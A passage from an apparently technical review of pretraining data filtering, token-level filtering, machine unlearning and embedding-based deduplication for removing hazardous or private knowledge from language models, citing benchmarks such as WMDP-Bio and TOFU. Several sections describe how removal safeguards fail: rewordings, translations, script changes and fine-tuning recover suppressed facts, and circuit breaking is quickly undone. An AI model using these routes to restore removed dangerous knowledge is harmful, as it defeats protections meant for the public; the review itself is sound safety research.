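O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of such a filter. They worked with knowledge related to biological threats but harmless enough to study openly. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics, which they used to build the filter.

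The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted the terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the researchers dropped those too common in general biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms. This is string matching, but it matches the vocabulary of a subject instead of the wording of a particular text. A paraphrase of a virology paper usually has to keep the names of the viruses and proteins, so it will often contain the same terms.

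The second stage is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, that reads the flagged documents and clears those that look harmless. It splits long documents into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, which helps it catch short passages in long texts. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at about 0.01, far below even odds.

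The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. Adding the classifier as a second stage reduced the share removed from the final phase to 5%. With a classifier threshold of 0.5, the two stages removed 0.9% of the documents from the main part. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, only about one in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed from the main part was on the subject.

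Building the filter and running both stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the compute for training one model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier, a step that a developer would not have to repeat for each new model.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models' knowledge of the filtered subject with a multiple-choice test and a completion test. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the completion test, they scored each option separately and counted the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

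| Filter in main part / final phase | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge. On the completion test, the filtered models scored within two points of guessing, but on the multiple-choice test they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

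One explanation is that the remaining documents taught the models something too weak to show on the harder completion test. Another is that the models ruled out wrong options using general biology or patterns in how the questions were written. Such patterns are a serious problem in the original benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Dropping the 405 questions reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The second explanation seems more likely given the completion scores, but those scores could have fallen by only 11 points.

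Under the counterfactual standard, the second explanation wouldn't count as a failure of the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so the gap between them remained.

### Rewritten and corrupted documents

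The study didn't report a separate test of paraphrases, but its data allow a rough estimate. Because the web contains much more than scientific papers, the researchers had a language model rewrite each paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They used these versions to train and test the filter, but kept all versions of a paper in the same split, so the filter was never tested on a new version of a paper it had been trained on.

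The blocklist flagged 98.0% of the on-topic documents in this test, about three quarters of which were rewrites. Even if every document it missed was a rewrite, it flagged over 97% of the rewrites. Any string filter that compares rewrites with the original papers would catch far fewer.

The figure is probably too high for web text. The rewriting model had only 8 billion parameters and may have kept most of the technical terms, which a popular account might avoid. The terms also came from papers in the same collection as the test papers. The researchers used an English-language web dataset, so their results provide little evidence about other languages.

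Even with 98% recall, a blocklist can miss many documents. The main part of pretraining used about 410 million documents. If 0.9% of them were on the subject, as the classifier's results at a threshold of 0.5 suggest, the blocklist would have missed more than 70,000 out of nearly 4 million. The filtered models still scored close to chance on the completion test, so this many documents need not teach a 6.9-billion-parameter model much that the test can detect. A larger model might learn more from them.

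O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the final phase of training. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways, once with plausible but wrong technical details and once with irrelevant school-level biology. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, although the researchers had expected them to make the models know even less.

The researchers suspect that these documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, text that shares a subject's vocabulary but not its facts can restore part of a benchmark score. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting, since the researchers told Claude to preserve common knowledge in the first version. Either way, a developer can't conclude from a higher score that the model has regained the dangerous knowledge.

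### Further training and information in the prompt

Fine-tuning helps show whether a model lacks some knowledge or merely fails to express it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. This suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned most of it.

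The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards. The researchers note that this is still not a large amount of fine-tuning. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be obtaining good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering gives no such protection when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. They lacked facts about the subject but could still read a passage and use it. A model with access to a search engine could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find. The researchers note that a person could also find such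 information without the model.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, although the combination didn't withstand every attack the researchers tried. The models' ability to use supplied text can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because it could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive research and withhold that database from everyone else.

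Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. The model was only slightly harder than an unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up a willingness to comply from almost anywhere. One pair of small models is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the result is consistent with the findings on subliminal learning.

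### Recall on synthetic and real documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting hazardous documents. The simplest matched the names of hazardous substances and similar terms. Another flagged documents on which a model trained on hazardous text had a much lower loss than an ordinary model. The two most accurate methods used language models as classifiers, one fine-tuned on labelled examples and the other given written instructions.

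The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some by answering hazardous and harmless exam questions. On these documents, the classifier with written instructions, also based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The fine-tuned classifier, a much smaller model, scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole training set would have been too expensive, so the researchers scanned it with the small classifier.

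Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of harmless knowledge did not drop significantly at this threshold. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, which makes it hard to tell how well the method would work on a more capable model.

When Chen and colleagues added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second filtering step, the model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling further, even though this classifier had the highest F1 score of all. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. A second step that only reviews documents flagged by the first also can't raise recall, because it can clear documents but not find new ones. If their second step worked this way, some of the documents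 it cleared probably carried hazardous knowledge.

A filter's recall on synthetic documents can be a poor guide to how much hazardous material remains in the training data after filtering. The synthetic documents are a language model's answers to exam questions, so they are short, clear and entirely about the subject, and the documents that a filter is most likely to miss have none of these qualities.

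Adding the list of hazardous names as a parallel check didn't consistently help either. The fine-tuned classifier had probably caught most documents containing those names, so the remaining knowledge must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from documents that use other terms or from general chemistry and biology that the researchers wanted to keep.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents handles short passages badly. If a long and otherwise harmless article contains one paragraph on the filtered topic, the developer must either keep the paragraph or lose the article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a little French, and the model learned some basic French from them.

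Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier labelled every token in the training data as medical or not, using the words on both sides because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

They used the labels in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, so the error signal at those positions in the gradient formula is zero. *Removal* also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't use them as context for other words.

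With 521-million-parameter models, the researchers varied the threshold so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of ability on medical text, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did, even though the document classifier was more accurate at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89. A correct decision about a document can still discard many harmless tokens or keep some medical ones.

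With token removal, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The trained models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend well below the smallest one. The test also measures how well models predict medical words, which is exactly what the method stops training them to do, as the researchers acknowledge.

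Filtering had less dramatic but still strong effects on other tests. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering reduced the correctness of free-form answers to common health questions at least tenfold, and document filtering reduced it less. General knowledge scores didn't noticeably fall, although token filtering slightly weakened performance in biology.

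Both filters became more effective as the models grew, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Larger models treat paraphrases more like copies, which should help them learn more from whatever a filter misses, but larger unfiltered models also learn more. The filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, only more slowly. A large filtered model could therefore know more medicine than a small one, which is what matters if the developer cares about an absolute level of danger.

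Filtering also resisted fine-tuning better than RMU, a leading unlearning method. To regain the unfiltered model's performance on medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they used bigger models, different safeguards and tests of factual knowledge instead of loss on medical text.

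Token removal unexpectedly made refusals easier to control. After the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were poor at telling branches of medicine apart, so token removal wouldn't help a developer who wants a model to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

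### Mislabelled text

Any classifier makes mistakes, and a model that learns efficiently might need only a few missed examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to wrong labels. To compensate, they lowered the threshold of a poor classifier until it caught most of the medical tokens, though this also removed many harmless ones. With enough pretraining compute, even an inaccurate classifier could then filter effectively. The model never learns from the extra harmless text that is removed, so this approach suits developers who have data to spare.

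The researchers also found that a token classifier, unlike a document classifier, could improve on weak labels. Their labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of the topic. A small classifier trained on these noisy labels needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

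Gradient routing is another way to deal with mislabelled text. In ordinary training, any text can change any of the model's weights, whereas gradient routing sends the updates from text labelled as hazardous to a chosen part of the model, which the developer can later delete. Anthropic researchers proposed a version called selective gradient masking in December 2025.

This approach might reduce the harm from documents the filter misses. Once the chosen part has begun to specialize in the hazardous subject, an unlabelled document on that subject should activate it too, so some of what the model learns from the document could end up there. Rathi and Radford describe this robustness as holding in principle. It depends on having enough labelled examples to establish the specialization. Every missed document can still update the rest of the model, so the benefit should shrink as the share of missed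 documents grows. A missed document in another language would be a particularly useful test, because its knowledge will reach the chosen part only if the model represents the two languages similarly.

### Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot released a rare comparison from a frontier-scale model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model steadily became better at exploiting software vulnerabilities during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Before releasing the weights, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

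A version trained without this removal solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's internal hacking test within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released model. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model kept most of its ability and was still much better at these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

Documents that the filter missed can't account for all of the 81%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever it learned about security during K3's original pretraining. Some of the ability must also come from general programming skill, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works. Each task also supplied the source code and a short hint, much as the biology questions supplied an abstract, so a model could solve some tasks by reasoning about the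 code, without remembering any text about attacks.

The comparison can't separate these sources, because Moonshot changed two stages of training at once and compared only two versions of the model. It also can't show whether removing the documents or the practice tasks contributed more to the 9.5-point drop. To find out, Moonshot would have to train versions with each kind of data removed separately, and check a sample of the remaining data to estimate the filter's recall. A stricter pretraining filter could help if security text in K3's pretraining data accounts for much of the ability, but if general programming skill accounts for it, the set $C$ would include much of the code that makes the model useful.

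## Unlearning and the limits of the forget set

Filtering only works before training, and many removal requests arrive later. A person may ask developers to delete her address from a released model, or a publisher may discover its book in the training data. Developers can respond with unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. Their list of texts or questions to remove, called the forget set, can miss variants just as a string filter does.

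### How unlearning methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model towards two goals at once. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $\mathcal{L}_F$ falls as the model forgets the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_R$ stays low if the model keeps its performance on a retain set of things it should still know, and the two constants $\lambda$ set the balance.

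Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only the first term and runs ordinary training in reverse. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing the answer's probability down long after the model has stopped giving it. This also damages other abilities because, by the first-order rule, an ascent step on one text raises the loss on any other text with a similar gradient. Such texts include paraphrases of the forgotten text, but also harmless text on related subjects. A common fix, called gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

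Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, 0.77 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and 0.18 once it has become ten billion times less likely. (Such a large drop isn't unusual for a long answer, whose probability is a product over many tokens.)

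Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set. TOFU, a widely used benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, makes this practical. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the pairs and then make it unlearn some. They fine-tune a second model on only the rest.

In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2025) removed 5% of the questions from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A model retrained without those questions scored 0.63 for general usefulness, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.00 for gradient ascent. The paper also tested whether each model's probabilities for right and wrong answers differed detectably from the retrained model's, as a p-value below 0.05 would indicate. NPO passed with 0.09, while gradient ascent failed with about $10^{-119}$. A model that produces gibberish no longer gives the forgotten answers, but it doesn't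 behave like a model that never learned them.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Why did the reactor shut down on Tuesday?" with the answer "a coolant leak". After unlearning, the model no longer gives that answer to this question, but it still does when asked "Which fault stopped the plant this week?" The method has suppressed the fact under one phrasing but left it in the weights.

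The other failure can occur even with perfect retraining. If a paraphrase of the deleted report is still in the data, the retrained model answers both questions. A better algorithm for imitating this retrained model wouldn't help, because the forget set left out the paraphrase.

A correct answer to a reworded question can mean that the forget set was incomplete or that unlearning suppressed the answer under only one phrasing. To tell which, a developer needs a model retrained without the forget set. If that model also answers correctly, the forget set was incomplete. Benchmarks built on invented facts mostly rule out an incomplete forget set, because no other text mentions those facts, so they test only for suppression under one phrasing.

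### Asking in other words

Singh and colleagues tested how much a single phrasing overstates forgetting. They wrote 100 questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess. Three language models together produced 15 rewordings of each question. The researchers also asked the questions with three unrelated question-and-answer pairs placed first, which encourages a model to answer. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version.

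By this measure, the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31 percentage points higher than on the single-question test, and some unlearned models scored as much as 43 points higher. Unlearning therefore doesn't explain all of the difference. Any model will score higher with more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering each wording correctly would answer at least one of 15 wordings correctly 54% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The increase beyond 31 points is better evidence that some methods suppress particular phrasings.

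Several methods still did well on this stricter test:

| Method | Facts still recalled in any version | Related questions answered | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

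The win rate is the share of general requests on which a judge model chose the unlearned model's response, with ties counting as half. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. JensUn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and to match the original model's predictions on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions.

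The choice of divergence affects the first training steps most. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the usual loss has a gradient of size 2.0 with respect to the model's outputs, while JensUn's is about 0.007. The usual loss therefore changes the model abruptly before the retain term can counteract it.

The results were less clear-cut on a second benchmark, where the researchers tried to remove knowledge of ten famous people from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Training the model to reply "I don't know" lowered worst-case recall only from 78.6% to 74.8%. NPO lowered it to 50.4% and JensUn to 6.1%. With 20 people and the same settings, worst-case recall after JensUn was 16.9%.

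A milder test finds less hidden knowledge. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, reworded each TOFU question once and tested a 1-billion-parameter model that had unlearned 5% of the questions. Their own method, which stops unlearning once the loss on the forget set reaches a chosen level, left 1.1% of the reworded questions answerable. Two other methods, BLUR and PDU, left about 60%, close to the original model's 61.5%. A high score on reworded questions can mean that the model never forgot the originals, rather than that rewording uncovered hidden knowledge. This was the case for BLUR with a forget set twice as large, where the model answered 28.8% of the questions in their original wording and 27.0% when reworded.

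Besides paraphrases, Asif and Amiri tested harder questions that took two or three steps of reasoning to reach the forgotten fact, and questions in another language that asked for an answer in English. All six methods scored lower on forgetting for the multi-step questions than for paraphrases, and slightly lower again across languages. Their own method's score fell from 0.44 on paraphrases to 0.38 on multi-step questions and 0.37 across languages, and NPO's fell from 0.41 to 0.34 and 0.33. The order is plausible, but the gap between the two methods is about as large as the variation between runs. The scores also lack a clearly comparable baseline for the original wording, so they don't show how much forgetting the paraphrases undid.

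### Asking in other languages

A much larger study covers 174 combinations of language and script. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned three small models on invented facts in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model in the language it had learned from, and stopped once it had forgotten about 95% there. For every model, they trained a counterpart without the forget set. If $p_{\text{FT}}$, $p_{\text{U}}$ and $p_{\text{O}}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer before unlearning, after unlearning, and in the counterpart, the remaining access is

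$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}}.$$

This is 1 if unlearning did nothing and 0 if it matched the counterpart. The share removed is $1-R$:

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
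| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Translating only the question usually didn't recover the fact, but translating both the question and the answer often did, especially after RMU. Russian was the worst language for RMU in 27 of 70 models, so the gaps aren't confined to languages with little training data. Gradient difference removed more than 100% of the learned signal, making the correct answer less likely than in a model that had never learned the fact.

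These percentages can make the leak look larger than it is, because in many languages there was little to remove. Fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

Even a change of script can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. After a model unlearned facts through Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, the probability it assigned to one author's genre fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question used that alphabet. When the same question used the Devanagari script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The two versions have the same words in the same order but share almost no tokens.

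Skow and colleagues also sorted English rewordings into 25 types, including an unchanged control. After unlearning, changing a question's modal verb made the correct answer more probable than competing types did 67.6% of the time, the highest rate of any type they ranked. That rate was already 77.7% before unlearning, so this may just be an effective way to ask. The rates for changing subordinate clauses, and for changing whether the sentence is a question or a command, rose by about 4 points each after unlearning, which is slight evidence that these changes get around unlearning in particular.

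### Facts learned from several paraphrases

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a fact is easier to remove from a model trained on several paraphrases of it, even though such a model can recall the fact in more ways. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on invented facts, using either one description of each fact or three, then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

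The paraphrases made recall easier. When the fact was worded in a new way, one Llama model gave the missing detail a probability of 0.47 after training on one description and 0.68 after training on three. But in 44 of 48 comparisons, facts learned from three descriptions were at least as easy to unlearn as facts learned from one.

Unlearning is "easier" here if the model loses less of its other knowledge as it loses the target knowledge. The researchers tracked both losses as unlearning progressed and summarized them as an area, which is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge decline at the same rate and higher if the target declines faster. One version of this measure corrects for how well the model knew the facts at the start. In that version, the area averages about 0.03 higher across all 24 set-ups for facts learned from three descriptions, which is a real but modest effect. Every exception to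 the overall pattern also occurs in that version.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages. A fact learned from several wordings starts out more accessible, then declines somewhat faster during unlearning, relative to everything else. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study of biographies, varied wordings led the model to attach each detail to the person's name instead of to the surrounding text. This may explain the faster decline. If questions in many wordings all depend on that one association, weakening it should affect them all. Wu and colleagues didn't examine their models' internal states, so this explanation remains untested. It also gives no reason to leave paraphrases in the training data, since unlearning is unnecessary if the model never learns the fact.

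Facts were harder to remove separately when they appeared in the same passage. In one experiment, each training text was a short biography that mixed facts to remove with facts to keep. Gradient ascent removed both at nearly the same rate, with areas between 0.45 and 0.54. Removing everything about a person worked better, and so did training on biographies that stated each fact in its own sentence. Real web pages rarely separate facts this way, so it may be difficult to remove someone's address while keeping facts about her career.

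### Adding variants to the forget set

One response to suppression is to unlearn several wordings of a fact at once. Wu and colleagues compared forget sets with one new description of each fact to forget sets with several. For task vectors, the extra descriptions raised the corrected area by about 0.05 on average, and by as much as 0.10. For gradient ascent, the average gain was only about 0.01. Because this measure accounts for the loss of other knowledge, the extra paraphrases seem to help slightly without making the trade-off worse.

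Singh and colleagues' forget set included five paraphrases of each question, written by a different model from those that wrote the test questions. JensUn's 0% on the test wordings therefore shows that forgetting spread to phrasings it hadn't trained on, but not that one phrasing would have been enough.

Translations help more, but they have a clearer cost. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on facts in six languages each, then used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in one, three or all six:

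| Languages in the forget set | Forgotten answers given in full | Gibberish answers | Loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

The last column is the average drop in the probability of correct answers that the model should have kept. This drop was the same with six languages as with English alone, so the main damage was to the quality of the text. The gibberish rate is for questions about the forgotten facts, where broken output may matter less than elsewhere, but a user who gets nonsense in reply to an ordinary-looking question could guess that something has been deleted.

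Translating every request into 174 languages is impractical, so Skow and colleagues developed COVER, a method for choosing a few. It searches for a set of languages such that every other language is close to at least one of them in the model's hidden states. Compared with the average choice of three languages, COVER reduced the remaining access in the other languages by 8–27%. For news articles with human translations, the reduction was at most 6%. Similarity in hidden states therefore gives a rough indication of where forgetting will spread.

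Some methods handle paraphrases without a larger forget set because they don't try to erase anything. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the weights unchanged and compares the embedding of each question with those of the forgotten material. If they are close, the system shifts the model's activations away from that material. Reworded questions gave the same results as the originals because the embedding model places paraphrases near each other. However, a shift computed from a paraphrased forget set suppressed the answers less.

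The shift can work for a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The shift can also overcorrect. In a test that used the loss to guess which texts the model had trained on, the AUC fell from almost 1.00 to about 0.25. That is below chance, so an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every guess and get an AUC of about 0.75.

### Whether the knowledge returns

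As with the filtered biology models, further training helps show whether a fact is gone or only suppressed. If the model can answer correctly again after training on another subject, the fact was still in the weights.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on data unrelated to the five historical events. After gradient difference, the share of facts recalled in at least one version rose from 2% to 51%, two thirds of what the original model knew. After RMU it rose only from 12% to 14%, and after JensUn from 0% to 3%. Fine-tuning on questions about neighbouring subjects, such as other space missions, raised recall to 24% for RMU and 23% for JensUn, even though the questions didn't contain the forgotten answers. Doubling the length of unlearning kept JensUn at 3% in this test but made almost no difference to RMU.

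They also retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions about two events. It could then answer 5% of the questions about the other three, rising to 15% with five times as much training. Storing the weights at lower precision, which is known to restore knowledge after some other methods, had little effect. These results are good, but they cover only one method on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For most other methods, a low score straight after unlearning is weak evidence of how the model will behave once someone fine-tunes it for another purpose.

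### When perfect retraining keeps the fact

None of these tests deals with an incomplete forget set. The evidence that an incomplete set can leave information in a model comes from training without any unlearning method. Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained their models, which still completed many of those passages word for word. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, and the models revealed personal details without having trained on the original text.

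Unlearning can sometimes remove facts that would survive retraining without the listed documents. Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove facts that a model had learned from unidentified documents in its pretraining data, using a forget set of newly written questions about those facts. A model retrained without any particular list of web pages would almost certainly still know that the Challenger broke up after 73 seconds, because the fact appears on so many other pages.

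Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this under more controlled conditions. For facts learned from three descriptions, they ran unlearning once with those exact texts and once with a single new description. The corrected area averaged 0.625 in both cases. The developer may therefore not need to find every text that taught a fact, as long as the forget set states the fact. A restatement is less likely to work for removing a passage's exact wording, which it doesn't contain, or a disposition with no visible connection to the text that carried it.

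The right baseline for judging an unlearned model depends on the removal request. If a newspaper wants its articles to have no influence on a model, the baseline is a model trained without those articles, even if it learned the same news elsewhere. If someone wants her address gone, the baseline is stricter: a model trained without any text that gives the address. This stricter standard is hard to test with real facts, but researchers could test it directly with invented ones. They could teach a model ten wordings of each fact, put three in the forget set, and compare the unlearned model with one retrained without those three and another retrained without all ten.

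Unlisted variants also matter after a successful removal, because developers often continue training a model on newer or larger datasets. The model can begin to relearn the fact from a single overlooked paraphrase in that data. To prevent this, developers would have to search each new dataset for text with the same content, whatever its wording.

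## Similarity thresholds and what they cost

Developers usually compare embeddings to find texts with the same content as a removed text. A paraphrase can have a similar embedding even if it shares no run of words with the original, so this search finds many texts that string filters miss. It also finds texts that only share the original's subject, so the developer has to decide how similar two embeddings must be before the program deletes a text.

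### From vectors to deletions

The first step is to compute a vector for each document. An embedding model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long documents exceed that limit. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a language model for manufacturing, describes splitting each document into 512-token chunks and averaging their vectors.

Averaging chunk vectors can hide a short passage in a long document. Suppose a page has eight chunks, one of which is an exact copy of a removed text. If the other seven are about unrelated subjects, so that all eight vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the page's average vector and the removed text is only $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$. The chunks of a real page usually have more in common, which raises the similarity, but it could still easily fall below a threshold of 0.8. Comparing chunks separately avoids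 the problem but requires many more comparisons.

The second step is to find pairs of similar vectors without comparing every pair. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, uses a standard algorithm called k-means to sort the vectors into $k$ clusters of neighbours, then compares only vectors in the same cluster. If the clusters are equally large, the number of comparisons for $n$ documents falls from about $n^2/2$ to $n^2/(2k)$. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this procedure on video with 10,000 clusters, which would cut the comparisons by a factor of about 10,000. The developers kept the highest-resolution version of each duplicated video and removed about 30% of their training data this way. The procedure can miss duplicates near the border between clusters, because they may be sorted into different ones.

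An alternative is an index for approximate nearest-neighbour search, which quickly finds most of the vectors closest to a given one. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for fine-tuning data that uses such an index alongside hashing and MinHash. The toolkit saves the index to disk, so it can compare each new batch with everything it accepted earlier. A developer could index a removal list in the same way and check every new dataset against it.

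In the last step, the program deletes texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. For deduplication it keeps one text from each group, and for a removal list it deletes all the matches. Some developers use a language model to check whether a pair has the same content before deleting texts.

### What a similarity score means

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often similar texts are true duplicates, using about 128,000 pairs of test problems and training texts. Under 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. They suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 as a practical compromise.

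A threshold of 0.8 would therefore be fairly precise on their data, but it could miss most duplicates. They also tested a filter that deletes training texts with a similarity of at least 0.8 according to UniXcoder, an embedding model for code. It removed only 0.20% of the duplicates they found for MBPP, fewer than OpenAI's old 50-character rule did.

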